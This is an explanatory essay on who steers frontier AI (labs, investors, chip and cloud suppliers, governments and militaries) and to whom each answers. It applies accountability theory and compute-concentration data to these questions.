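# Who steers frontier AI: companies, investors, governments and the military, and to whom they answer

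## What it means to steer a technology and to answer for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Training such a model takes specialised chips, very large data centres and a lot of money, so few companies attempt it. Their choices affect far more people than took part in making them. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, treats this as a problem of political economy in *Democracy should have the keys* (2026), asking who holds power in an AI economy and to whom they answer.

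The companies that train frontier models are called labs, even when they are divisions of larger companies. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Labs need computing power, or compute, to train and run their models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of theirs from hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle; most lists add Meta). Hyperscalers buy chips from a few makers, mainly Nvidia. Investors put up the money. Governments write the rules and sometimes give direct orders, and militaries buy the products. These roles overlap a good deal. Google, for example, trains models, owns data centres, designs its own chips and holds a stake in Anthropic, a competitor. Scholars disagree about which of these actors is really in charge.

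Some would add AI itself to the list. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) describe certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, because such systems shape what happens at scale, whether or not they have anything like a mind. That may be a fair description of power, but it does not help us find someone to answer for it. *No One to Blame* (2026) points out that nobody can sue, fine or imprison an actor without legal personhood. A person or an organisation therefore has to answer for the system.

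### Five decisions

To steer a technology is to make, or to block, the decisions that set its course. For frontier AI there are five:

- what to train: how large a model, on which data, for which abilities;
- when to release it, if at all;
- who gets access, which might mean the public, paying businesses or a single government;
- for what uses;
- with which safeguards, such as tests before release and filters against misuse.

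Different people control different items on this list, so "Who steers AI?" has no single answer. A lab's executives normally choose what to train, but a supplier that is short of chips can hold them back without taking part in the decision. A military customer may care much more about permitted uses than about the release date.

Being able to object to a technology is also different from being able to stop it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and finds that different groups hold them, with no structure connecting them. According to the paper, the companies build the systems and make the decisions. Independent evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings, but they cannot stop them. Investors can factor risk into the price they pay, though they more often reward speed, and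 each government's rules apply only within its borders.

### An actor and a forum

Accountability is hard to define, partly because people use the word as praise. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality an organisation may have, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that either exists or does not. Only the second sense helps show who answers to whom.

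In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever receives the account, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or, in some cases, a journalist. Bovens was writing about the European Union, which critics kept accusing of "accountability deficits" although nobody had an agreed way to establish whether one existed.

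The actor first gives the forum information about what it did and, after a failure, explains why. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and passes judgment by approving the accounts or condemning the policy. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a forced resignation or a career ruined by bad publicity.

Scholars disagree about whether that last stage belongs in the definition. Some think explanation and debate are enough, but Bovens sides with those who say that sanctions must at least be possible, since that possibility distinguishes an actor who has to answer from one who volunteers information. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (Keohane, 2003) gives an extreme example that strongly supports this view. Stalin was formally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, but a member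 who demanded an account from him would soon have been killed. The forum does not have to impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman often has no power to punish anyone but still gets results, because parliament can put pressure on the minister, and the minister on the agency.

This definition excludes several things that often pass for accountability. Transparency alone is not enough, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it. Whether a lab that publishes a safety report is accountable depends on who can question the report and what they can do next. Consultation is not accountability either, since it gathers opinions beforehand and involves no judgement afterwards. Less obviously, the definition also excludes control. Orders, financial incentives and laws all direct conduct, but in Bovens's terms they are not accountability unless the actor must also explain itself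 to a forum. A government that orders a lab to change a model is steering the lab but has not thereby called it to account, and the order raises the question of who can call the government to account for giving it.

It can also be hard to identify the actor, because large organisations act through committees, drafts and inherited routines, and an outsider can rarely tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can get round it by holding the whole organisation liable, by blaming whoever is at the top, by treating every member as answerable, or by working out each individual's share. Courts often choose the organisation, which spares them from working out who did what. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on each consequential decision at a lab, so that responsibility cannot be lost in a committee. They add that the name is worthless if the record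 cannot change anything.

### Those who grant power and those who live with it

Bovens's scheme establishes whether an actor answers to somebody, but not whether that somebody is the right one. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane had taken up this problem two years earlier in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), an article about global institutions that contrasts two models. In the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power. In the participation model, they answer to those whom their actions affect.

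Their example is the World Bank. Governments created it and fund it, and the largest financial powers control its board. Its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had to leave after he badly antagonised the US government. Under the delegation model, that is how accountability should work. Under the participation model, the Bank answers to the wrong people and should answer instead to the poor people whose lives its loans change. Supporters of the two models can therefore both demand "more accountability" and mean incompatible things.

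Voters in a democracy both grant power and live with its effects, so a government that answers to those who grant it power mostly answers to those it affects as well. In a company, shareholders delegate power to managers and hold them accountable, sometimes severely. But shareholders have a common interest in profit, and Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect them to object when the firm gains at outsiders' expense. So a company can be thoroughly accountable to its owners without being accountable to anyone else it affects.

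Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms by which one party can hold another accountable. Keohane's earlier list had eight, but the joint article dropped elections, which do not exist at the global level. The table restores them because labs operate in countries that hold elections. Its last column illustrates how each mechanism might apply to a lab.

| Mechanism | Who demands the account | What the power-holder stands to lose | At a lab |
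|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Career, pay, room to act | The chief executive removes a head of research |
| Supervisory | A body with authority over the organisation | Office, freedom of action | The board removes the chief executive |
| Fiscal | Funders | Money | A backer withholds the next instalment |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from authority to liberty | A judge awards damages |
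| Market | Investors and consumers | Sales, cheap capital | Customers move to a rival |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation | Other labs stop sharing security findings |
| Reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige | Researchers turn down job offers |
| Electoral | Voters | Office | None: voters can remove only the officials who oversee the lab |

Grant and Keohane class the market, peer and reputational mechanisms as forms of participation. This overstates how much participation the market allows. Customers and investors take part, but someone who loses work to a model and never subscribed to it can't put pressure on the company by cancelling.

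### A test in five questions

Put together, the two accounts yield a test that works on any of the five decisions:

1. Who decides?
2. Must they explain the decision?
3. To whom?
4. Can that forum impose a consequence?
5. Do the people the decision affects have a say in the forum?

The first four questions come from Bovens, and the last from Grant and Keohane. An arrangement can do well on all four of Bovens's questions and still leave most people out. Under clause 61 of Magna Carta, an early example in *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), the barons of England elected twenty-five of their number to watch over King John. Any four of them could confront him with an offence and demand redress, backed by the threat of armed force. This was a forum with a real sanction, but only the barons controlled it.

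A modern minister is an easier case. Suppose a health minister closes a regional hospital. The minister decides, and although civil servants did the drafting, in the Westminster tradition the minister takes the blame for their work. The minister must explain the closure to parliament, which can call for a resignation. The patients who now travel further can vote, as can their neighbours, and members of parliament know it. The answer to each of the yes-or-no questions is yes. The last yes is weak in practice, since a voter has a single ballot for hundreds of decisions, and Keohane notes research suggesting that elections punish past conduct less than people suppose.

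If the minister's decision harms people abroad, parliament can still question and punish the minister, but those people have no vote in choosing parliament. Grant and Keohane warn that democracy at home can even work against outsiders, because it makes governments responsive to their own citizens at other people's expense. This matters for frontier AI, which a few countries produce and much of the world uses. Nor can everyone affected have a seat. On that principle, they remark, anyone who buys petrol could join the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. They find no global public that could act as an electorate. The fifth question therefore often has only a partial answer, because only some of the people affected have a say through their own government.

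A further weakness is that accountability works after the fact. It influences conduct beforehand only because actors expect to be held to account, which is little help when a decision cannot be undone. Bovens counts a forum's veto among the possible consequences, while Grant and Keohane class vetoes separately, as checks and balances. In the US constitution, for example, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is accountability. However vetoes are classified, the power to block a decision is more valuable than the power to punish it when the harm would be irreversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise the same concern when they ask what will happen once AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

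### Legal, market and political accountability

The charge of "power without responsibility" dates from 17 March 1931, when Stanley Baldwin, leader of Britain's Conservative opposition, made it against the newspaper owners Lord Rothermere and Lord Beaverbrook. They were using the Daily Mail and the Daily Express to back their own candidate against Baldwin's party in a London by-election to be held two days later. The phrase came from Baldwin's cousin, Rudyard Kipling, who according to the Kipling Society had coined it in 1916 in conversation with Beaverbrook.

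The press owners were subject to the law. The newspaper report *BALDWIN HITS OUT* records that Baldwin said in the same speech that counsel had advised him he could sue for libel, but that an apology would be valueless and he would not touch the damages "with a barge pole". The owners also needed readers and advertisers. Voters rejected the owners' candidate but could not vote out the owners themselves, who kept their newspapers.

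Legal accountability means having to justify one's conduct in court under formal rules. Bovens considers it the least ambiguous kind, because the standards are already written down. But a court may have little to apply to a new technology if legislators have written no rules for it.

Under market accountability, a company answers to investors and consumers, who usually punish it by taking their money elsewhere. Keohane concedes that demands for an explanation may play only a small part, which makes market accountability a marginal case under Bovens's definition. It still has force, as publicly traded companies disclose far more about themselves than private ones do.

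Political accountability, or political responsibility, means answering to the people a decision affects, through elections or institutions that elections control. A company can be politically accountable without an elected chief executive if a regulator that answers to a legislature can question and penalise it.

Critics say the labs have the first two kinds but lack the third. After Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the world should accept some bad outcomes for the sake of AI's benefits, Austin (2026) wrote in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that "nobody elected Altman". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that "no one" elected him either, according to Bolt (2026) in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*. The stronger complaint is that no institution makes the labs answer for their decisions, since nobody elects the head of a car company either. Austin cites a poll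 in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. A lab that chose to follow such standards would be responsive to the public, but it could stop following them at any time.

Austin goes too far in saying that executives and officials alike decide "without any form of political accountability". Officials in an elected government answer to somebody, however poorly the process works, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has opened an inquiry into the industry. The gap in accountability is easier to see in the "morally binding" safety accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the accord makes each company's board responsible for its audits and names no public body that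 could demand a report or punish a breach.

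## Competing accounts of who is in charge

Many observers think the companies run frontier AI, and a safety accord that leaves each company's board responsible for its own audits gives that impression. Others believe the companies take direction from the firms that finance them and provide their computing, or from governments, or that companies and governments depend on each other too much for either to lead. Some think competition drives everyone and nobody is in charge. The answer affects whom reforms should target, since regulating the labs would target the wrong firms if cloud providers set the labs' direction.

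### The companies

Ian Bremmer, a political analyst who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021) that a few very large technology companies had become strong enough to take control of economies, societies and even national security away from states. He calls such a world "technopolar" and contrasts it with the order dating from the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, under which states hold final authority within their borders.

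AI strengthens his case, because much of what is known about the most advanced models' abilities stays inside the few labs that build them. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

Bremmer's main example comes from the war in Ukraine. Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online in 2022 with its Starlink satellites, but Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone strike on Russian ships. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of six essays, includes a different version by Alina Utrata, in which Musk disabled existing access to thwart a Ukrainian counteroffensive. In both versions a private owner made a military decision. Utrata points out that Musk did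 not have to lobby anyone or threaten to withdraw an investment, since he "could simply (and perhaps literally) press a button". This is infrastructural power, which comes from owning what others cannot do without. It is greatest where there is no substitute, as with Starlink in Ukraine. AI labs have less of it over most of their customers, who can turn to a rival.

In the same collection, Maha Rafi Atal argues that some technology owners want to be sovereigns, governing other people without outside interference. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies levy taxes and set up courts if they bought 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion, but he soon backed down. The founder of Praxis, a venture that wants to run its own territory, tried to buy Greenland but could not, because it was not for sale. These episodes are better evidence of ambition than of power,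 because the would-be rulers needed a state to give them the land.

Bremmer revised the thesis in 2025 in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. Governments had fought back with export bans and industrial policy, and technology leaders who once hoped to escape the state were trying to capture it. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump return to office and received wide authority over federal agencies. Bremmer now sees a technopolar United States facing a China in which the companies serve the Communist Party. But one of his explanations is that frontier technologies "can't scale without state support", which concedes a great deal to the view that governments are in charge. Musk's time in government was also short and ended in a quarrel with Trump.

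The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal statement of Catholic teaching, argues that even if the companies have this power, they may have no right to it. Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on capital and labour. He agrees with Bremmer that private and often transnational companies now drive innovation, with more resources than many governments. But he wants to "disarm" AI by "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern" (quoted by Fried in *Who Governs the Machine?*). He considers regulation necessary but insufficient, and asks first who holds the power and how they use it.

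### Capital

An AI lab looks less independent given what it has to buy. *Silicon Empires* (Srnicek, 2026) divides the AI economy into four layers, which *AI interregnum* (Cerkez, 2026) summarises as hardware, infrastructure, models and applications. In hardware, Nvidia holds up to 92% of the market for graphics chips. In infrastructure, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google share about 64% of the market. There is much more competition in models, which as many as 96 organisations released in 2023. Model-makers therefore compete with one another while relying on a handful of suppliers.

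The suppliers are often the investors too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023. Srnicek also describes "control without ownership", in which a large company hires away a start-up's staff without buying the start-up, and so avoids regulatory scrutiny.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the owners of capital also shaped the science. Around 2012 it became clear that existing algorithms performed much better with more data and compute. The large technology companies had plenty of both and quickly hired the people who could use them. The institute thinks it is no coincidence that the field came to equate bigger with better. That may be right, but bigger models did work better, so researchers with no stake in a data centre also had reason to want them. The institute says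 its argument holds whether or not AI works, so the argument does not depend on its remark that AI "often doesn't", which is now badly outdated.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in 1977 why an elected government might go along with all this. Governments need jobs and growth, but private owners decide whether to invest, which gives rise to what he called the "privileged position of business". Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, applies this idea to Musk's dealings with the German state of Brandenburg over a Tesla factory. Business's position means that some reforms hurt the government that makes them. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Without conspiring or even complaining, employers would hire fewer people, the economy would slow, and voters would blame the government, so ministers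 who foresee this drop the idea.

This argument is serious because AI attracts so much investment that no government would lightly drive it away. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* puts one year's investment in AI at $670 billion, all of it private, which is a slightly larger share of national income than the United States spent on railways in the 1850s.

An old objection to Lindblom is that businesses seldom agree on what they want, and Srnicek makes the same observation about AI. According to the review in Public Seminar (2026), he says Nvidia wants open trade so that it can sell its hardware worldwide, while OpenAI and other start-ups want to restrict foreign access to that hardware. He attributes Washington's reversals on chip exports to this disagreement rather than to Trump's temperament. When investors and suppliers want conflicting policies, officials have room to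 choose.

Each faction also needs the state's help. Data & Society's *What Does Silicon Valley Want?* borrows the term "political capitalism" from Dylan Riley and Robert Brenner, who argue that US firms increasingly seek their returns by investing in politics. The essay takes this as a sign of the industry's strength, but it could equally be a weakness, since officials gain leverage over a company whose profits depend on public contracts.

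### The state

A state can fine companies, break them up, forbid their exports or refuse to enforce their contracts, and it has police to back its decisions. The historian Quinn Slobodian therefore dismisses technology investors' talk of leaving the United States behind. Slobodian (2024) called these investors "nothing more than techno-contractors" who do paid work for the government they say they no longer need.

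China offers the clearest evidence of state control over companies. From late 2020 its government fined technology companies, blocked mergers and stopped a $34 billion share offering by Ant Group, a financial technology company. As Public Seminar's reviewer notes, the government was willing to give up financial gains to keep control. Segal also has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command.

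The American evidence is harder to interpret. When technology executives sat in the front row at Trump's inauguration in January 2025, some observers concluded that they had captured the state, and others that the Republican Party had brought them under control. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) contrasts these readings, but the seating doesn't show which is right. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, writing in the same collection as Atal, have better evidence that the state conscripts companies into its rivalry with China. They cite the Trump administration's reprimands of Apple for failing to move its supply chain to the United States.

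Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that the US government increasingly treats frontier models as strategic assets under its own authority. She gives three reasons why a government might refuse to let a supplier set the terms of use:

- Phrases such as "autonomous weapon" and "human in the loop" are vague, and democracies leave such judgements to legislatures, courts and military authorities.
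- If every company writes its own restrictions, a single operation could satisfy one supplier and breach the terms of another.
- A supplier that can suspend its service in a crisis has something close to a veto over the state.

Fried also points to June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every user worldwide.

Her reasons explain why some authors treat the military as an actor in its own right. It is legally an arm of the state, but its commanders need to know that a product will still work in the middle of an operation, whereas a regulator mainly wants the product to be safe. The military also has a large budget of its own, which it can use to reward some companies and pass over others without any new law on AI. Companies influence the military too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026)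 describes how technology firms remade US defence contracting and gained access to Pentagon money.

The main problem is that this account describes only a couple of states. Europe has laws and courts, yet the June order cut off its users overnight, and a French government advisory council called the episode the "kill switch" come true. Even Washington relies on the labs to learn what their models can do, so its officials may not know enough to use their authority well.

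### Mutual dependence

In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue that states and companies can each strengthen or weaken the other, and they give one case study for each of the four possibilities. They object to treating the relationship as a fight that one side must win.

| Who acts | Strengthening the other side | Weakening the other side |
|---|---|---|
| State | The Trump administration removes AI rules and backs Stargate, a data-centre venture worth up to $500 billion | The European Union imposes audits, disclosure rules and fines |
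| Company | The Chinese lab DeepSeek supplies models for public services and surveillance | Meta's platforms carry Russian propaganda to US voters, and dissent to Russians |

Each possibility can work by political, economic or technical means. A government that wants to restrain a lab might demand an audit, impose a fine or cut off its electricity. Singh and Reuel admit that they have no measure of power and cannot tell whether Meta deliberately undermined governments or merely gave others a channel for doing so.

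A larger problem is that almost any event fits somewhere in the table, so the scheme cannot be wrong. It needs a further claim, that companies and governments depend on each other and so neither will push a dispute to a complete break. Bradford (2026) supports half of this claim, that governments rely on technology companies for growth and for their geopolitical aims. Bremmer's remark about state support backs the other half, that companies rely on governments.

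The government's dependence on AI companies is clearest in the military. According to Segal, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts, while Anthropic's model Claude was supporting US operations in Iran. The June export order ended in something like a bargain. Washington lifted it within weeks, reportedly after Anthropic agreed to strengthen safeguards and give the government access to future models before release.

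AI labs and the government need not depend on each other equally. The Pentagon can choose among several labs, but an American lab has only one federal government. The side that can replace the other sooner will usually get its way, and over time its influence may closely resemble control.

### Nobody

Every participant might prefer a slower and safer course and still refuse to take it alone. Suppose two labs can each wait for more safety tests or release at once. If both wait, each gets a result worth 3, and if both rush, each gets 2. A lab that rushes while its rival waits wins the customers and gets 4, leaving the rival with 1. Whatever its rival does, each lab does better by rushing (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1). So both rush and get 2, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

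In one account, competition steers AI more than any individual leader does. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to this view at the Vatican's presentation of the encyclical. Fried reports that Olah argued developers cannot settle the ethical limits of their systems alone, because competitive and financial incentives shape the technology. Governments reason similarly about each other. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warns in a manifesto that America's adversaries "will not pause" to debate the merits of military technology. If this account is right, replacing a reckless chief executive would change little, since the successor would face the same pressures.

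Critics reply that some people profit from the race and help keep it going. The AI Now Institute says the industry uses rivalry with China to win public support and avoid scrutiny, and the Data & Society essay calls the race "a market maker". The arithmetic also assumes that each lab would rather see everyone wait than everyone rush. A lab that expects to win may prefer the race, in which case its leaders are choosing to race. A government can also change the numbers by penalising any lab that skips the tests, although its law will not bind competitors abroad.

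### What each account predicts

More than one account may be correct, since different actors control different decisions. The accounts differ most clearly when the parties disagree, because only then can we see whose wishes prevail.

| Who is in charge | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The companies | A lab refuses a government's demand and suffers no serious loss | Labs regularly change releases or safeguards when officials or backers insist |
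| Capital | A lab changes course because a backer or cloud provider made money or compute conditional on it | A lab overrides its main backers and they keep paying |
| The state | A lab obeys a costly order that it opposes, and the order stands until the government's own aims are met | A government drops an order because investors threaten to go elsewhere |
| Companies and states together | After a rupture both sides return, each having given up something it had called essential | One side breaks off for good and manages well without the other |
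| Nobody | Labs slow down when a rule binds all of them, and not before | One lab delays a model for months on its own and keeps its customers and backers |

Lindblom's mechanism is the hardest to detect by studying disputes, because a minister who never proposes a rule, for fear of losing a data centre, leaves no dispute to study. The best available evidence may be a comparison between governments that badly need the investment and governments that do not.

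## Chips, data centres and rented computing power

A supplier of chips or data centres can slow a lab down without a board seat or legal authority over it. Whether that amounts to steering depends on how easily the lab can switch suppliers, which varies greatly along the supply chain. Much of the best public data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that pieces it together from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

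### Machines, factories and chip designs

ASML, a Dutch company, builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that can print with it. ASML decides which chipmaker gets the next machine, and the Dutch government can refuse an export licence. Since a machine runs for years after delivery, a refusal mainly stops a factory from expanding. ASML does not supply AI labs such as OpenAI or Anthropic directly, so it could hurt one of them only by hurting everyone else whose chips come from the same factory.

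That factory usually belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but rely on TSMC to make them, and TSMC decides how much of its capacity each customer gets. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data explains that Google sets the overall architecture of its processors, called TPUs, while the American chip company Broadcom does the physical design and deals with TSMC on Google's behalf. A lab that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's therefore still depends on TSMC. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a shortage of memory delays orders just as a shortage of factory capacity does.

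Nvidia is far ahead of the other designers. Its data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion two years later. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025 at 65.5%. Srnicek's figure of up to 92% covers only graphics chips, which excludes the processors that Google and Amazon design. Demand exceeds supply, so Nvidia can choose whom to serve first and on what terms. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data cites an analyst firm's estimate that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less per server than smaller cloud companies.

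Nvidia's freedom to refuse customers is limited, though. Its five largest customers account for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, and two of them, Google and Amazon, already have their own alternatives. Nvidia also depends on companies that buy almost nothing from it directly. Its annual report mentions "one AI research and deployment company" whose cloud rentals contributed meaningfully to its revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies this company as very probably OpenAI, so Nvidia would lose money by cutting off OpenAI's supply of chips.

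### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, counting Meta, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch estimates the numbers from financial data. For Nvidia, it divides revenue by average prices to estimate how many chips were sold, then allocates them to buyers using analysts' estimates, company statements and spending on data centres. It assigns Google's TPU chips to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. To add different chips together, it converts them to "H100 equivalents" by comparing each chip's maximum rated speed with that of Nvidia's H100. For example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

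The conversion is rough because rated speed doesn't reflect memory or software. The ownership figures are also rough, because Epoch credits a technology company with a data centre even when outside investors own part of it, and counts rented chips as belonging to the company that rents them out. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) also records that until April 2026 the group had in effect counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by about 5%. These problems don't seriously weaken the finding that five companies own most of the world's AI compute, but a change of two or three percentage points in their share could easily be noise.

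Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers. That figure excludes chips they rent abroad and smuggled chips. Epoch later estimated that smugglers brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents in 2024 and 2025. That is 1.5 to 8% of the world total of roughly 20 million, so smuggling might have more than doubled the Chinese share, but it would still have been far below the American share.

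Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production data, of where the chips are rather than who owns them. It reports that since 2022 about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The gap is even wider between the largest sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Most of the people who decide how the world's AI compute is used therefore answer to American courts and shareholders, wherever their users live.

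### How concentrated each layer is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the authorities treat those from 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated.

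Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of 2025 give Nvidia 65.5% of chip design, Google 21.6%, AMD 5.0%, Amazon 4.9% and Huawei 2.9%. The index is then

65.5² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,800,

more than two and a half times the threshold. These are one quarter's shipments, whereas the ownership figures count chips accumulated over several years. Switching to accumulated chips makes little difference. Epoch AI gives Nvidia over 60% of all AI compute, and Google's TPUs come to about 20%, so those two firms alone bring the index to about 4,000.

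The index for ownership lies between about 1,150 and 1,600, which is moderately concentrated. Google's 25% contributes 625. The other four hyperscalers share 46%, which would add 4 × 11.5², or 529, if split evenly, for a total of 1,154. The actual split is certainly less even. But none of the four owns more than Google, and Meta has about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, or 11.5%, so the most uneven split possible brings the total to about 1,470. The remaining 29% belongs to many smaller owners. The largest of these is probably CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips and has about 4%, so the smaller owners together can add at most 125.

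That figure is lower than talk of a handful of giants controlling AI would suggest, but it probably understates how hard it is for a lab to find a supplier, because not every owner rents out its computing power. Meta has no cloud business, and Google rents out or sells services on only about half of its machine-learning compute. The figure for chip design also understates the difficulty for a lab that wants to buy its own chips, because at the end of 2025 Google and Amazon were still keeping the chips they designed for their own data centres. Among the three designers that sold to outsiders, Nvidia had 89%, and the index comes to about 8,000. TSMC also makes the chips for four of the five designers, a dependence that an index of designers doesn't measure.

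Google may eventually weaken Nvidia's hold on the market, but its share of new AI chips has probably hardly changed since late 2025. Epoch reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's figure for the last quarter of 2025. Total sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so they also double in about three quarters.

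### Electricity, permits and the votes of November 2026

The chips need buildings and electricity, which public bodies can refuse. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Demand on that scale affects other users of the grid. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) gives examples of the conflicts and of how authorities respond. In parts of London, a shortage of grid capacity delayed new housing where data centres were competing for connections. Ireland's utilities regulator adopted a special connection policy for data centres, and Ohio introduced tariffs meant to put more of the financial risk on large users. In Chile, an environmental court required the assessment of one project in Santiago to include the effects of climate change.

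On 3 November 2026 American voters decided on data centres directly, rather than through regulators or courts. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states that would restrict construction in various ways, according to Political Wire (2026) in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that the industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

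Data centre siting is the only part of the supply chain where voters have used a direct veto, and the veto's effect is limited. A town can keep a data centre out, but the company can then apply in the next county. Marciniak notes that the biggest customers are large enough to affect a utility's plans yet free to choose among jurisdictions. A refusal also gives residents no say over which model a lab trains, when it releases the model or which safeguards it adds.

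Many refusals together could still matter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a year's delay would be a serious setback. But the delay would hurt whichever lab had planned to use the site, however careful that lab was, and help a rival that had already built elsewhere.

### Landlords and tenants

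OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. The table gives estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). They cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users). xAI has since merged into SpaceX, and Epoch lists it as SpaceXAI.

| Lab | Compute used (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main source in 2025 |
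|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent company, with some rented |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own sites |

The figure for OpenAI is among the most reliable because the company disclosed its power capacity. The figure for Anthropic rests partly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. The figures for DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide their chips.

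The five estimates add up to 6.1 million. The share of the world total this represents depends on how many of the 20 million chips sold were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts that number at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The five labs then used between 38% and 51% of the total, which fits Epoch's judgement of "probably" under half, and OpenAI used between 11% and 15%. Much of the rest runs other companies' models, or the systems that choose posts and advertisements on services such as Instagram. A lab that wants more compute can try to outbid the companies using these chips.

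The rental contract sets the number and type of chips the lab gets, the start date and the price. A cloud provider's terms of service may also forbid certain uses and allow the provider to suspend an account. The provider has even more control when it sells a lab's models through its own cloud service. The lab may then be unable to move the machines running those models to research, even if it urgently needs them there.

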